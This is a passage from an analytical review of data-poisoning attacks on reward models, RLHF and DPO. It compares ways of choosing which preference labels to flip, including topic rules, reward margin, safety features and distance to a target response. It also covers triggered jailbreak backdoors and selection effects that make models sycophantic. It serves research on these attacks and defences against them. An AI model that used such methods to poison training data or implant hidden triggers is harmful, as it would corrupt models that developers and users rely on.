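For both models, the largest drop came between 50% and 75%. As with feature B in the earlier example, random flips within a group should reverse the preference learned from its labels only when they cover more than half of the group. The classifier detects hate speech in a comparison but not which response contains it, so some flips will favour the less hateful response. RankPoison avoids these wasted flips because its first step checks the direction of every flip.

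The experiment had no control with random flips from the whole dataset, so the accuracy figures alone don't show that choosing by topic did more damage than chance. At a poison rate of 25%, DistilBERT lost 6.7 points and GPT-2 lost 3.3. These figures cover all topics, so they could hide a strong effect on hate speech. In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, the larger Pythia-2.8B lost 4.8 points after uniform random flips at 30%.

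The platform study looked for such an effect by scoring 1,284 texts related to hate speech. The poisoned reward models generally gave these texts higher scores than the clean models did, and the study takes this as a sign that the poisoned models encourage hate speech. But a model could raise its scores for every text without changing any preference, so the result means little without a comparison on harmless text.

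The tests on language models are more informative because a single clean reward model scored all the outputs. Three sizes of GPT-2, from 117 million to 762 million parameters and all tiny by current standards, were trained with one pass of PPO. Outputs from the poisoned models tended to score lower, even when the platform had flipped only a quarter of the flagged comparisons. The pattern was not consistent, and the scores for the largest GPT-2 moved towards zero.

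*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* compares selecting examples by topic with selecting them at random, although its attack also edits the prompts. Poisoning only conversations about murder worked at a poison rate of 3%, compared with 5% for random selection, but had limited effect on other harmful topics.

### Goals that leave no mark in the text

Text rules work best when a trait is easy to detect and few other comparisons teach the model anything about it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) showed that a reward model can learn to prefer such a trait from very little data. They removed every response containing a list from a preference dataset, then added pairs that were identical except that the preferred response used a list. Without the added pairs, the reward model chose the version with a list in 51.0% of tests. This rose to 71.5%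 when roughly 100 added pairs made up 0.14% of the data, and to 77.5% when added pairs made up 0.7%.

An attacker who can only flip labels would struggle to match this. Zhang and colleagues wrote pairs that differed only in the list, so each pair pushed the model in exactly the intended direction. Existing responses differ in many ways, and a flip that favours lists may also favour errors or rudeness. The unflipped comparisons may counteract the flips too, which could be why flipping 5% of the labels had a strong effect on exclamation marks but a more modest one on length. Almost every comparison has one longer response, so the model still learns a great deal about length from the labels that the attacker leaves alone.

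With a classifier, a text rule can cover any trait that a reader could recognise in a single comparison. Some goals have no such trait. For example, an attacker might want a model that flatters users by agreeing with their mistakes. A rule that searches for compliments would find some useful comparisons, but it would miss comparisons where the flattering response repeats a false claim.

Recent work suggests that useful comparisons can look unrelated to the goal. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) introduced Logit-Linear Selection, which gives a language model an instruction describing a trait, then keeps the comparisons whose labels best agree with that model's preferences. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) used it to select subsets of Tulu 2.5, an open preference dataset. Training on these subsets made models sycophantic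 or misaligned, including models other than the one used to select the data.

No rule about length, keywords or topic would have found those comparisons, because the signal was visible only in the model's probabilities. The method shows that a model's own scores can identify which comparisons matter when nothing in the text does. It selects comparisons without flipping any, so it does not show that flipped labels could produce the same traits.

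## Does a large reward margin mark the most damaging pairs?

When no word or topic identifies the useful comparisons, an attacker can use a model's scores instead. The simplest method is to train a model on the original labels, rank the comparisons by reward margin and flip the ones at the top. In those comparisons, the model scores the annotator's chosen response furthest above the rejected one, so flipping them ought to do the most damage. This selection made attacks on DPO much stronger, but an earlier study of RLHF with PPO found almost no benefit over random flips.

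### What the margin changes and what it doesn't

Each flip raises the loss by the comparison's margin $m$, so flipping the $B$ comparisons with the largest margins raises the clean model's training loss more than any other set of $B$ flips. A flip also reverses the direction of the comparison's gradient and changes its weight from $\sigma(-m)$ to $\sigma(m)$.

| Margin | Loss before | Loss after | Gradient weight before | Gradient weight after |
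|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

At a margin of 3, the comparison has a weight of only 0.05, so the model has almost stopped learning from it and deleting it would change very little. Flipping it gives it a weight of 0.95 in the opposite direction.

Under a linear reward model, however, a flip always shifts the gradient by the feature difference $d$, whatever the margin, because the two weights in each row add up to 1. The size of the shift therefore depends only on the length of $d$, which is why Yang and colleagues rank comparisons by this length in their defence. A defender can compute this length before running DPO, and it stays the same even if an attacker has already flipped the label.

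So the margin determines how much the loss rises but doesn't affect the total shift in the gradient. The direction of the shift explains why. The argument below is a derivation for linear rewards, not an experimental result.

### A large margin means a push against what the model has learned

For a linear reward model with weights $w$,

$$m = w \cdot d = \|w\|\,\|d\|\cos\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the weights and the feature difference. Once the model has finished training, $w$ is the same for every comparison. A large margin therefore means that $d$ is long, or that it points in nearly the same direction as $w$, or both.

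The vector $w$ contains everything the model has learned from the labels. A flip adds $d$ to the gradient, and training steps against the gradient, so flipping a comparison whose $d$ is aligned with $w$ pushes the model away from what it has learned. For a set of flips $A$, the part of the push that opposes $w$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{i\in A} w\cdot d_i = \sum_{i \in A} m_i.$$

Selecting the comparisons with the largest margins makes this sum as large as the budget allows, so ranking by margin is the best one-step choice for an attacker who wants to undo the model's training as a whole.

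Other attackers want to move the weights in a chosen direction $u$. For them, the value of a flip is $-u \cdot d$. If $u$ points directly against $w$, ranking pairs by this value gives the same order as ranking them by margin, but if $u$ is unrelated to $w$, the margin may be of no use.

Suppose a model has learned a weight of 2 on safety and 0 on detail. Here are four invented comparisons:

| Preferred response / rejected response | Feature difference (safety, detail) | Margin | Push on safety | Push on detail |
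|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusal / dangerous instructions | (2, −1) | 4 | −2 | +1 |
| Careful, detailed answer / careless, brief answer | (1, 3) | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| Safe tip / slightly riskier tip | (0.5, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Brief answer / equally safe, detailed answer | (0, −3) | 0 | 0 | +3 |

An attacker who wants to make the model less safe should flip these comparisons in the order shown, from largest margin to smallest. An attacker who wants more detailed answers should start with the last one, which has the smallest margin. Flipping the comparison with the second-largest margin would work against that goal. Ranking by the length of $d$ doesn't help this attacker either, because the two longest differences, in the second and fourth rows, have opposite effects on detail that cancel out.

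RankPoison uses margins in the opposite way for the same reason. It aims to make answers longer, so it keeps the comparisons with margins near zero, because flipping them should barely affect what the model has learned about safety.

*DPOison-VL* (2026) gives a more general result for DPO in models that process images as well as text. The attacker crafts new comparisons, instead of flipping old ones, to reverse a particular preference. To a first approximation, each poisoned comparison's effect on the target margin depends on how well its gradient aligns with the gradient of that margin. The attacker therefore ranks candidates by their effect on the target, not by how confident the model is about them.

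In DPO, the margin has a narrower meaning. For the log-linear models that Yang and colleagues study, it equals $\beta(\theta-\theta_{\mathrm{ref}})\cdot d$, where $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the parameters before preference training. Subtracting $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ removes what the model had already learned, so the margin measures alignment with what the preference data added. If those data are about harmlessness, they mostly add a tendency to refuse harmful requests. An attacker who wants a harmful model wants to reverse that tendency, so this is the most favourable case for margin ranking.

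Even then, every comparison starts with a weight of 0.5, because DPO starts from the reference model and every margin is zero at the first step of the victim's training. A flipped comparison reaches a weight of 0.95 only if the model learns the original preference from the rest of the data. That is likely when $d$ is aligned with $w$, because many other comparisons support the same preference. The flip keeps influencing the model throughout training, but it opposes the best-supported preference in the dataset.

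The argument holds only approximately for a neural network, because the gradient shifts change during training. The approximation is best when training moves the parameters only a short distance.

### Margin ranking against DPO

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested this selection on language models in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, the published version of their 2024 study. Their "DPO score" for a comparison is its margin under DPO's implicit reward, which is high when preference training has made the preferred response much more probable relative to the rejected one. To compute it, the attacker trains a model with DPO on the clean dataset and measures how probable each response is under that model and under the reference model. The attacker then ranks all the comparisons and poisons those with the highest scores. The ranking itself needs no gradients, but the attacker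 needs the full dataset and enough computing power to run the victim's training once beforehand.

Pathmanathan and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. One is that it maximises the error of the cleanly trained model, which is correct because each flip raises the loss by $m$. The other is that the selected comparisons have a large influence on the DPO gradient, judging by the number that multiplies each comparison's gradient. This is wrong, because that number is $\sigma(-m)$, which is smallest for the comparisons they select and becomes large only after the flip.

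The experiments used 42,537 comparisons from Anthropic's harmlessness data and three open models with about 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. The attacker reversed the labels of the selected comparisons and added a trigger to the end of their prompts. In the control, the attacker did the same to comparisons drawn at random from the whole dataset.

On 200 test prompts, GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a request the model should refuse). A reward model trained on clean data also scored the answers with and without the trigger. The table shows the results after five passes over the data. Each cell lists random selection first and margin ranking second. Higher numbers mean a stronger attack in every column.

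| Poison rate | Llama 2, GPT-4 harm rating | Llama 2, reward gap due to trigger | Mistral, reward gap due to trigger | Gemma, reward gap due to trigger |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 2.26 / 3.42 | 0.08 / 2.46 | 0.14 / 1.62 | −0.12 / 2.49 |
| 1% | 2.20 / 3.46 | 0.36 / 2.95 | 0.58 / 4.57 | 1.80 / 5.00 |
| 4% | 3.43 / 4.24 | 3.02 / 5.55 | 3.01 / 6.22 | 5.25 / 5.98 |
| 5% | 2.93 / 4.32 | 4.26 / 5.80 | 3.57 / 6.85 | 6.27 / 7.23 |

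Margin ranking beat random selection in every condition tested. On Llama 2, poisoning 0.5% of the data by margin produced the same harm rating as poisoning 4% at random, so the attacker needed about an eighth as many comparisons. The advantage was smallest on Gemma at 4% and 5%, where random selection already worked well. At 0.1%, or about 42 comparisons, neither method had a clear effect on Llama 2 or Mistral.

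The random control's harm rating drops between 4% and 5%, which is odd, especially because the reward gap rose. The published rating for 5% is 2.93 after two, four and five passes, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

At the lowest poisoning rates, margin ranking's advantage also depended on how long the victim model trained. With 0.5% poisoning, Llama 2's harm rating after two passes was nearly the same for margin ranking (2.09) and random selection (1.99). After five passes, the gap was 1.16 points. The advantage appeared sooner in Gemma, whose reward gap after two passes at the same poisoning rate was 2.65 with margin ranking and 0.23 with random selection. With 4% poisoning, Llama 2's harm rating after two passes was already 4.18 with margin ranking, compared with 2.45 with random selection.

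Some of the gain may come from avoiding flips that favour safety. Every label in this dataset is supposed to mark the less harmful response, so flipping any of them should favour harm. But annotators make mistakes, and a reward model trained on these data agrees with only about 73% of test labels. If the model is right about the other 27%, then 100 random flips contain 73 that favour harm and 27 that favour safety, a net gain of 46 for the attacker. If the attacker flipped only comparisons with positive margins, without ranking them, all 100 flips would favour harm. By this rough count, selecting on the sign of the margin alone could double the effect of the flips. The sign probably doesn't account for the whole eightfold saving, but only a control drawn at random from the comparisons with positive margins could separate its effect from that of the margin's size.

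### Without the trigger, the attack needs far more flips

The clean comparisons in those experiments do little to counteract the flips because none of them contains the trigger, so the model is never trained to stay safe when the trigger appears. The flips only have to establish a new association, and comparisons with a large difference in safety establish it faster.

Attacking Mistral was much harder when Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped labels without changing the prompts. Flipping 25% of the labels, chosen by reward margin, had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random, and they consider even 25% impractical in the real world. Random selection with a trigger worked better than margin ranking without one.

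Flipping 50% of the labels at random is expected to cancel the original labels completely. The chosen flips matched that result, which suggests that they roughly undid the safety training without necessarily teaching the model to prefer harm.

The linear model shows how flipping a quarter of the labels could be enough. Before any flips, the labels' total support for the learned weights is the sum of all the margins. Each flip reduces that total by twice the comparison's margin, because it removes support and adds an equal amount of opposition. The total therefore reaches zero when the flipped comparisons hold half of the original sum. Suppose eight comparisons have margins of 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0, for a total of 14. Flipping the first two removes $2 \times 7 = 14$ and reduces the support to zero. Random selection would take four flips, on average, to remove as much. The number of flips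 that targeting saves depends on how unequal the margins are, and it would save none if they were all the same.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also checked whether the highest-scoring comparisons were too similar to each other, since an attack using mostly violence-related comparisons, for instance, might miss other kinds of harm. They took a larger set of high-scoring comparisons, grouped the prompts into three or ten clusters by meaning and drew evenly from each cluster. In triggered runs on Mistral with 1% poisoning, the reward gap after five passes was 4.57 with plain margin ranking and 4.35 with ten clusters. At 0.5%, clustering gave a slightly larger gap, 1.73 compared with 1.62. Spreading the flips across topics made no clear difference, perhaps because the model learns a general willingness to comply from any kind of harmful request. Ranking by projection onto the average gradient beat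 random selection but not the DPO score.

### Why did the same idea fail with PPO?

Rando and Tramèr had already tried a very similar selection method on the same dataset in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Their "oracle attacker" trains a reward model on the clean labels, then poisons the comparisons with the largest reward gaps between the harmless and harmful responses. As in the DPO experiments, the attacker reverses the labels and adds a trigger to the prompts. They concluded that the results were very close to those of random poisoning.

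The detailed figures are less uniform than that. The table gives the share of about 2,200 test comparisons in which the reward model scored the safer response higher when the prompt contained the trigger. A lower share means a stronger attack. Without poisoning, the share was 73.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 76.3% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Poison rate | 7B, random | 7B, largest reward gaps | 13B, random |
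|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 29.1% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 26.9% | 28.4% |

Choosing pairs by reward gap did worse than random selection at a 0.5% poisoning rate and better at 3%. The apparent gain at 3% may be due to an unusually weak random run on the smaller model, which scored 38.2%. The larger model, also poisoned at random at that rate, scored 29.5%, almost the same as the smaller model under the oracle attack. The published figures include no repeated runs that could confirm whether the 38.2% was unusual.

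Rando and Tramèr also tested the oracle attack on a language model trained with PPO, again at a poison rate of 3%. Random poisoning failed at that rate unless PPO ran for two passes instead of one. They report success for the two-pass run and for the murder-only attack, but not for choosing pairs by reward gap.

Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO resists efficient attacks because it learns in two stages. A flip first has to distort the reward model, and the distortion then has to survive reinforcement learning. Each stage may weaken the attack. This could explain why a poisoned reward model doesn't always produce a poisoned language model, but it doesn't explain why the selection failed, because the oracle attack had no consistent advantage in the reward model even before PPO began. The reward model uses the same Bradley–Terry loss as DPO, so the derivation above also applies to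 it. Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that random poisoning affected DPO and PPO about equally, which would be surprising if the second stage filtered out poison in general.

Rando and Tramèr propose that RLHF withstands poisoning because it has to tolerate frequent disagreement between annotators. That might explain why the attack needs so much data, but it applies equally to random and chosen flips. DPO was trained on the same noisy labels and was still more vulnerable to chosen flips.

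The difference is probably due in part to how the two studies measured success. If the trigger made the 7B reward model reverse all its clean judgements, it would score about 27%. Random selection came close to that limit at a 4% poison rate, which left a better method almost no room to improve. Accuracy also doesn't measure how strongly the model prefers the harmful response. Rando and Tramèr found that poisoned reward models grew more confident in their wrong judgements as the poison rate rose, but they published no such analysis for the oracle attack. In the DPO experiments, GPT-4 and the clean reward model judged how harmful the answers were, and harmfulness can keep rising after accuracy has stopped falling.

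A limit on accuracy can't explain why the oracle attack did worse at 0.5%, where accuracy was far from that limit. The comparisons with the largest gaps may be too extreme. A model trained with the trigger only beside flagrantly harmful responses may not learn to reverse its ranking when the difference is subtle, and the accuracy test counts subtle and flagrant comparisons equally. The language model's answers to harmful requests might depend more on the flagrant comparisons. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

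The negative result is therefore solid evidence that choosing pairs by reward gap doesn't always help the attacker, but weak evidence that PPO protects against this kind of selection. A fair test would involve training DPO and PPO on the same poisoned datasets, repeating each run several times and measuring the answers' harmfulness the same way.

### Ranking by safety features instead

The experiments in *SAFER* show that flipping preference pairs chosen by reward margin can harm a reward model even without a trigger. They also test a more precise way to choose which pairs to flip.

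SAFER starts from a reward model trained on about 102,000 safety comparisons. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the reward model's internal activity as 16,384 features, of which only 64 are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as discriminatory content. SAFER picks out features whose activity differs greatly between preferred and rejected responses, then uses GPT-4o to rate how relevant each is to safety. It keeps only the 32 features that receive the highest rating.

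A response's score is the total activity of its safe features minus that of its unsafe features, divided by its length in tokens. A comparison's score is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, and the attacker flips the comparisons with the highest scores. This resembles a reward margin in which every feature unrelated to safety has a weight of zero. The attacker replaces the learned weights $w$ from the derivation with a direction that represents their own goal.

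*SAFER* compares this selection with random flips and with ranking by ordinary reward margin. For each set of flips, the researchers trained reward models from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2, then measured their accuracy on the safety and chat sections of RewardBench. Each cell gives the safety score, then the chat score.

| Model and selection: safety / chat | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% | 5% |
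|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1B, random | 93.24 / 91.90 | 91.89 / 89.94 | 92.03 / 88.27 | 92.84 / 84.08 |
| 1B, reward margin | 89.86 / 88.83 | 86.08 / 79.61 | 82.03 / 63.69 | 77.70 / 57.54 |
| 1B, safety features | 83.11 / 89.11 | 79.73 / 89.11 | 78.11 / 87.71 | 71.76 / 91.34 |
| 3B, random | 94.73 / 90.22 | 94.46 / 91.90 | 93.92 / 89.11 | 93.92 / 84.64 |
| 3B, reward margin | 93.24 / 86.59 | 92.97 / 81.56 | 87.84 / 69.27 | 81.08 / 54.47 |
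| 3B, safety features | 86.89 / 90.78 | 84.19 / 91.06 | 82.16 / 90.78 | 75.14 / 90.50 |

With no flips, the 1B model scored 92.30 for safety and 89.39 for chat, and the 3B model scored 94.86 and 89.11. Differences of a point or two mean little, because random flips at 0.5% appeared to improve both of the 1B model's scores.

Random flips had almost no effect on safety, even at 5%. At that rate, margin ranking lowered the safety score by about 14 points, but it lowered the chat score by more than 30, to not much better than guessing. Margin ranking opposes everything the model has learned, so the derivation predicts damage outside safety. It is less clear why chat fell more than safety. The training data were mostly about safety, so the model may have learned what makes an ordinary answer good from relatively few comparisons, and a preference learned from few comparisons is easier to reverse.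 The random flips fit this explanation, since at 5% they lowered both models' chat scores by about five points and barely changed safety.

Ranking by safety features damaged safety more than ranking by margin did at every rate, and it left chat almost unchanged. Flipping 0.5% of the labels this way, or about 510 comparisons, lowered safety roughly as much as flipping 2.5% by margin. An attacker who wanted to damage only safety would clearly prefer to rank by safety features. Ranking by margin would also be easier to notice, because a developer could hardly miss a reward model that fails at ordinary chat.

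These scores are for small reward models from 2024, and *SAFER* does not use those models to train a language model. The lost safety points might lead to many harmful answers or only a few.

An additional experiment on the 1B model helps separate the effect of targeting safety from the effect of feature quality. The researchers trained the autoencoder only on general text, skipping the step that tunes it on safety data. Flips chosen with these cruder features still spared chat, which never fell below 87.99. But they reduced safety less than margin ranking did at flip rates of 0.5% and 2.5%, where safety scored 91.08 and 85.14. They reduced it more than margin ranking only at 5%, where safety fell to 73.78. Restricting the ranking to safety features was enough to protect chat, but reducing safety more than margin ranking at the two lower rates required features tuned on safety data.

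## Does similarity to a target response mark the pairs to flip?

Promotion and demotion attacks can aim at a single response, such as one false medical answer. For these attacks, Wu and colleagues propose an intuitive rule called rank-by-distance, which flips the comparisons whose contents are most similar to the target. In their most striking experiment, flipping 0.3% of the labels moved a response from the bottom of a reward model's ranking to the top. The experiment had no random control and measured the score of only one response, so this figure is easy to misread.

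### How ranking by distance works

To promote a target, the attacker measures the distance between the target and the rejected response in each comparison, then flips the comparisons with the smallest distances until the flip budget runs out. The new labels favour responses that resemble the target, so training raises the scores of those responses and of the target. To demote a target, the attacker measures the distance to the preferred responses instead. If there are several targets, the attacker uses the distance to the nearest one.

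Wu and colleagues tried three ways to measure a response's distance from the target. RBD-Norm is the straight-line distance between the two responses' raw features, the numbers that the reward model receives as input. If the target's features are (1, 2) and the other response's are (4, 6), the distance is 5. RBD-Embedding applies the same calculation to a learned embedding, which is the internal representation of a reward model trained on the original labels. RBD-Reward is the difference between the scores that this model gives the two responses. An attacker has to train a reward model to use RBD-Embedding or RBD-Reward, but not to use RBD-Norm.

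Suppose the attacker wants to promote the answer "Keep basil in the refrigerator", and the dataset contains these five comparisons. All the numbers are invented.

| Preferred response / rejected response | Raw distance, target to rejected | Embedding distance, target to rejected | Reward distance, target to rejected | Embedding distance, target to preferred | Gain for the target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
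| Stand basil in water / Chill fresh basil in the fridge | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.70 |
| Stand basil in water, as cold blackens it / Never keep basil in the refrigerator | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.22 |
| Refrigerate basil in a dry bag / Refrigerate basil in a wet bag | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.00 |
| Keep tomatoes on the counter / Keep tomatoes in the refrigerator | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.48 |
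| Oil a bicycle chain / Wash a bicycle chain with bleach | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.26 |

With a budget of one flip, each distance selects a different comparison. Distance in raw features selects the one that rejects "Never keep basil in the refrigerator", which shares most of its words with the target but gives the opposite advice. Distance in reward selects the bicycle comparison because its bleach answer gets exactly the same low score as the target, although the two have nothing else in common. Distance in the learned embedding selects the comparison that rejects a reworded copy of the target, and this flip helps the attacker most.

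The last column comes from a short derivation for linear reward models, which is not part of the study. A flip adds the feature difference to the gradient, so training moves the weights in proportion to $\phi(y_l) - \phi(y_w)$, where $y_l$ is the rejected response and $y_w$ the preferred one. If their feature vectors have the same length, the score of the target $c$ rises in proportion to

$$\phi(c)\cdot\big(\phi(y_l)-\phi(y_w)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|\phi(c)-\phi(y_w)\|^2 - \|\phi(c)-\phi(y_l)\|^2\Big).$$

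For the reworded copy, that is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1.2^2 - 0.2^2) = 0.70$. A flip therefore helps most when the target is close to the rejected response and far from the preferred one, but rank-by-distance uses only the distance to the rejected response. With a second flip, the embedding would select the comparison between the two bags. The two responses are equally close to the target, so that flip would achieve nothing, whereas flipping the tomato comparison would have added 0.48.

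This weakness probably matters more for language models than for other uses of preference learning. The two responses in a language-model comparison answer the same prompt, so if one is close to the target, the other often will be too.

Ranking by reward distance also has an odd effect for the targets in most of these experiments. Wu and colleagues promoted the lowest-scoring response and also demoted the highest-scoring one. When the target has the lowest score, the responses closest to it in reward are the other low-scoring ones, whatever they are about. The attacker therefore flips the comparisons with the lowest-scoring rejected responses, which is like ranking by reward margin but ignoring the preferred response's score.

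### The 0.3% result

For the language-model experiment, Wu and colleagues used PKU-SafeRLHF-30k, a version of the safety dataset with about 30,000 entries, and kept only the harmlessness labels. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to follow instructions and trained reward models from it. They tested only distance ranking, because their gradient-based attacks needed too much computation for a model of this size.

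At a poison rate of 0.3%, or roughly 90 labels, the best attack raised the promoted target above every response in the comparison sample and pushed the demoted target below all of them. The learned embedding and the reward distance did about equally well. The experiment was run only once because it needed so much computation, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary with another target or random start.

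The definition of success also makes the result harder to apply to a deployed model. Wu and colleagues propose drawing the competing responses from the dataset, where most responses answer other prompts. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so it does little to constrain how scores compare across prompts. In use, a harmful answer has to outscore only other answers to the same prompt. A target that outscores every response in the dataset would meet that condition too, but some of those comparisons would be with responses that are never alternatives to it in use.

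### Why repeated responses help

Wu and colleagues attribute the low poison rate mainly to repetition in the dataset. It covers a fairly limited set of prompts and responses, so many comparisons contain identical responses. A target response often has many near-copies, and the attacker can flip the comparisons in which they were rejected.

In the linear model, this helps because pushes in the same direction add up, while unrelated ones combine into a much smaller total. Suppose 90 comparisons each reject an exact copy of the target in favour of a response that has nothing in common with the target or the other preferred responses. If every feature vector has length 1, flipping all 90 pushes the weights 90 units towards the target and only about 9.5 units in other directions.

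For log-linear DPO, Yang and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. Suppose no flip shifts the gradient by more than $b$, and the cosine similarity between any two shifts (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles) is at most $\mu$ in size. Then $K$ flips can't shift the gradient by more than

$$b\sqrt{K + \mu K(K-1)}.$$

For 90 flips with $b = 1$, the limit is 9.5 when all the shifts are at right angles, 64 when $\mu$ is 0.5, and 90 when $\mu$ is 1. In a dataset full of near-copies, many shifts point in similar directions, so the same number of flips can move the model much further. The limit doesn't guarantee that an attack exists, since the shifts could all point away from the attacker's goal.

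Repetition also has a drawback for the attacker. If 1,000 comparisons reject copies of the target, flipping 90 of them leaves 910 that still reject it. The ideal target has enough copies for the flips to reinforce one another, but few enough for the budget to cover most of them. Wu and colleagues believe that flipping any subset of the copies works well. They didn't remove the duplicates and repeat the attack, so repetition is a plausible explanation that hasn't been directly tested.

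A clean reward model gives near-copies almost the same score, so an attacker who ranks by embedding and one who ranks by reward would flip many of the same comparisons. This would account for the tie between the two distances. But the tie also has a less interesting possible explanation: flipping the comparisons with the worst rejected responses raises the worst response, whether or not those rejected responses resemble it. Measuring how much the two selections overlap would help distinguish these explanations.

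### What a random control would add

Wu and colleagues report no results for random flips on the language model, either in the main results or in the appendix. The 0.3% figure therefore shows how few targeted flips suffice, but it doesn't measure their advantage over random flips.

Uniform random flips would almost certainly have failed. If 90 of the 30,000 comparisons reject a near-copy of the target, 90 random flips would include an average of 0.27 of them. A more informative control would draw 90 flips at random from a broader pool, such as all comparisons that reject a harmful answer on the target's topic. If those flips worked equally well, an attacker could choose comparisons by topic without measuring distances.

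The first version of the study, which Wu and colleagues posted in February 2024, included uniform random flips in its experiments with three simulated robots. Random flips had little effect, while the targeted attacks worked. The text of the revised version no longer mentions this control. It covered only the robots, so it can't serve as the missing baseline for a language model, which has different data and a much larger network.

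### After reinforcement learning

A target's high score matters only if it changes what the language model writes. In the revised version of the study, Wu and colleagues extended the attack to RLHF and measured how often the resulting model chose the target response to a prompt. Without poisoning, the model chose it less than 1% of the time. The rate rose to 93% after flipping 1% of the labels, 93.5% after flipping 3%, and 99% after flipping 5%.

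These results weaken Pathmanathan and colleagues' suspicion that training in two stages protects RLHF from efficient attacks. A targeted attack survived reinforcement learning at a poison rate of 1%, at least for this very narrow goal. Tripling the number of flips added only half a percentage point, so most of the effect was already present at 1%.

Wu and colleagues describe the attack as somewhat weaker after RLHF than on the reward model alone, but the two experiments used different targets. The RLHF target was a randomly chosen response, which should be easier to promote than the lowest-scoring one. The lowest poison rate in the RLHF experiment was 1%, more than three times the rate that was enough for the reward model. It is therefore unknown whether 90 flips would have changed the language model's answers.

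### The best distance depends on the data

The same study also covers reward models for recommendations, simulated robots and video games, with five independent runs of each experiment. The recommendation data paired Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products, and the label favoured the review with the higher rating. The robot and game data paired short recordings of behaviour. The two items in a comparison could be unrelated, unlike two answers to the same prompt.

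Distance ranking worked very well on the recommendation data, where it clearly beat the gradient-based attacks. With a neural network as the reward model, its success rate was 60–70% at a poison rate of 1% and 100% at 5%, for both promotion and demotion. Attacks were less successful in the games, where the best reached nearly 50% success in promotion at a poison rate of 5%. Results for the robots ranged from nearly complete success at 1%, for distance ranking used to demote a target for the one-legged Hopper, to just over 50% at 10%, for the best method of promoting a target for Reacher or Walker2D.

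No single distance was best throughout:

| Task | How the distances compared in promotion attacks |
|---|---|
| Language model, LLaMA-7B | Learned embedding and reward about equal |
| Amazon reviews | Raw features clearly better than reward |
| Robots: Reacher and Walker2D | Raw features better than reward |
| Robot: Hopper | Raw features and reward about equal |
| Atari game: Pong | All three close, with reward slightly ahead |
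| Atari game: Breakout | Raw features worst |
| Atari game: Qbert | Raw features best, reward worst |

The raw features of a game are its pixels. They failed in Breakout but did nearly as well as the other features in Pong. In both games the ball matters a great deal but covers very few pixels, so this alone doesn't seem to explain the failure in Breakout. For the Amazon reviews, the raw features came from BERT, a language model that already represents much of a text's meaning, so they were closer to a learned embedding than pixels are.

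This variation makes the headline results somewhat optimistic. Wu and colleagues report the best-performing version of each type of attack, which they could identify only after training the victim's reward model on each set of flips. A real attacker would have to choose one distance beforehand. An attacker who chose reward for a game like Qbert because it had worked in Pong would have used the weakest of the three.

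Percentages also exaggerate how vulnerable the language model was compared with the other systems. Flipping 0.3% of the labels in the language-model experiment meant about 90 flips, while flipping 5% of the 4,500 training comparisons for the Amazon reviews meant 225. The poison rates differ by a factor of nearly 17, but the numbers of flips differ by only 2.5. In the Hopper dataset, the attacker demoted its target by flipping only about 12 of 1,250 comparisons. If a response has a limited number of similar responses, promoting it may take about as many flips in a large dataset as in a small one. The required poison rate would then fall as datasets grow.

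### One response is not a behaviour

Test accuracy fell only slightly in all four settings. The loss was minimal in the language-model experiment and stayed small for the robots at poison rates between 1% and 5%. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence of stealth, but it also shows that the attack changed few of the model's judgements. Suppose a reward model ranks 100 responses, and an attack moves the last one to the top while leaving the others in order. The attack has a success rate of 100%, but it changes only 99 of the 4,950 possible comparisons, or 2%. With 1,000 responses, it would change 0.2%. Such an attack would be hard to detect from ordinary test accuracy.

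A flexible reward model makes this kind of isolated change easier. On the Amazon data, the neural network fitted every clean training label, while a linear model fitted 92.3% of them. The attacker had to flip 10% of the labels to succeed completely against the linear model, twice as many as against the network. This may be because the network can learn an exception for the target and its near-copies, while a linear model has to adjust weights that affect every response.

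An attacker who promotes one harmful answer hasn't necessarily made the model harmful. Wu and colleagues repeated the robot, game and Amazon attacks with five targets at once and found broadly similar results, but five responses are still far from a general behaviour. For the language model trained with RLHF, they report only how often it chose the target, not whether its answers to other questions became less safe. RankPoison had the much broader goal of lengthening answers to every prompt. With the same base model and closely related data, it did no better than random flips at a poison rate of 1%, the rate at which Wu and colleagues promoted their single response with 93% success.

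Later evidence shows that a learned preference can also fail to spread to new prompts. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used DPO to train Pythia and Qwen models on data in which 10% of the comparisons were poisoned to favour responses with a negative view of AI when the prompt contained a trigger. The models learned the preference in those comparisons, but on held-out prompts the attack succeeded only 30% of the time with Pythia and 7% with Qwen. The attack relied on a trigger and did not select comparisons by distance, so it is only indirect evidence about promoting a target.

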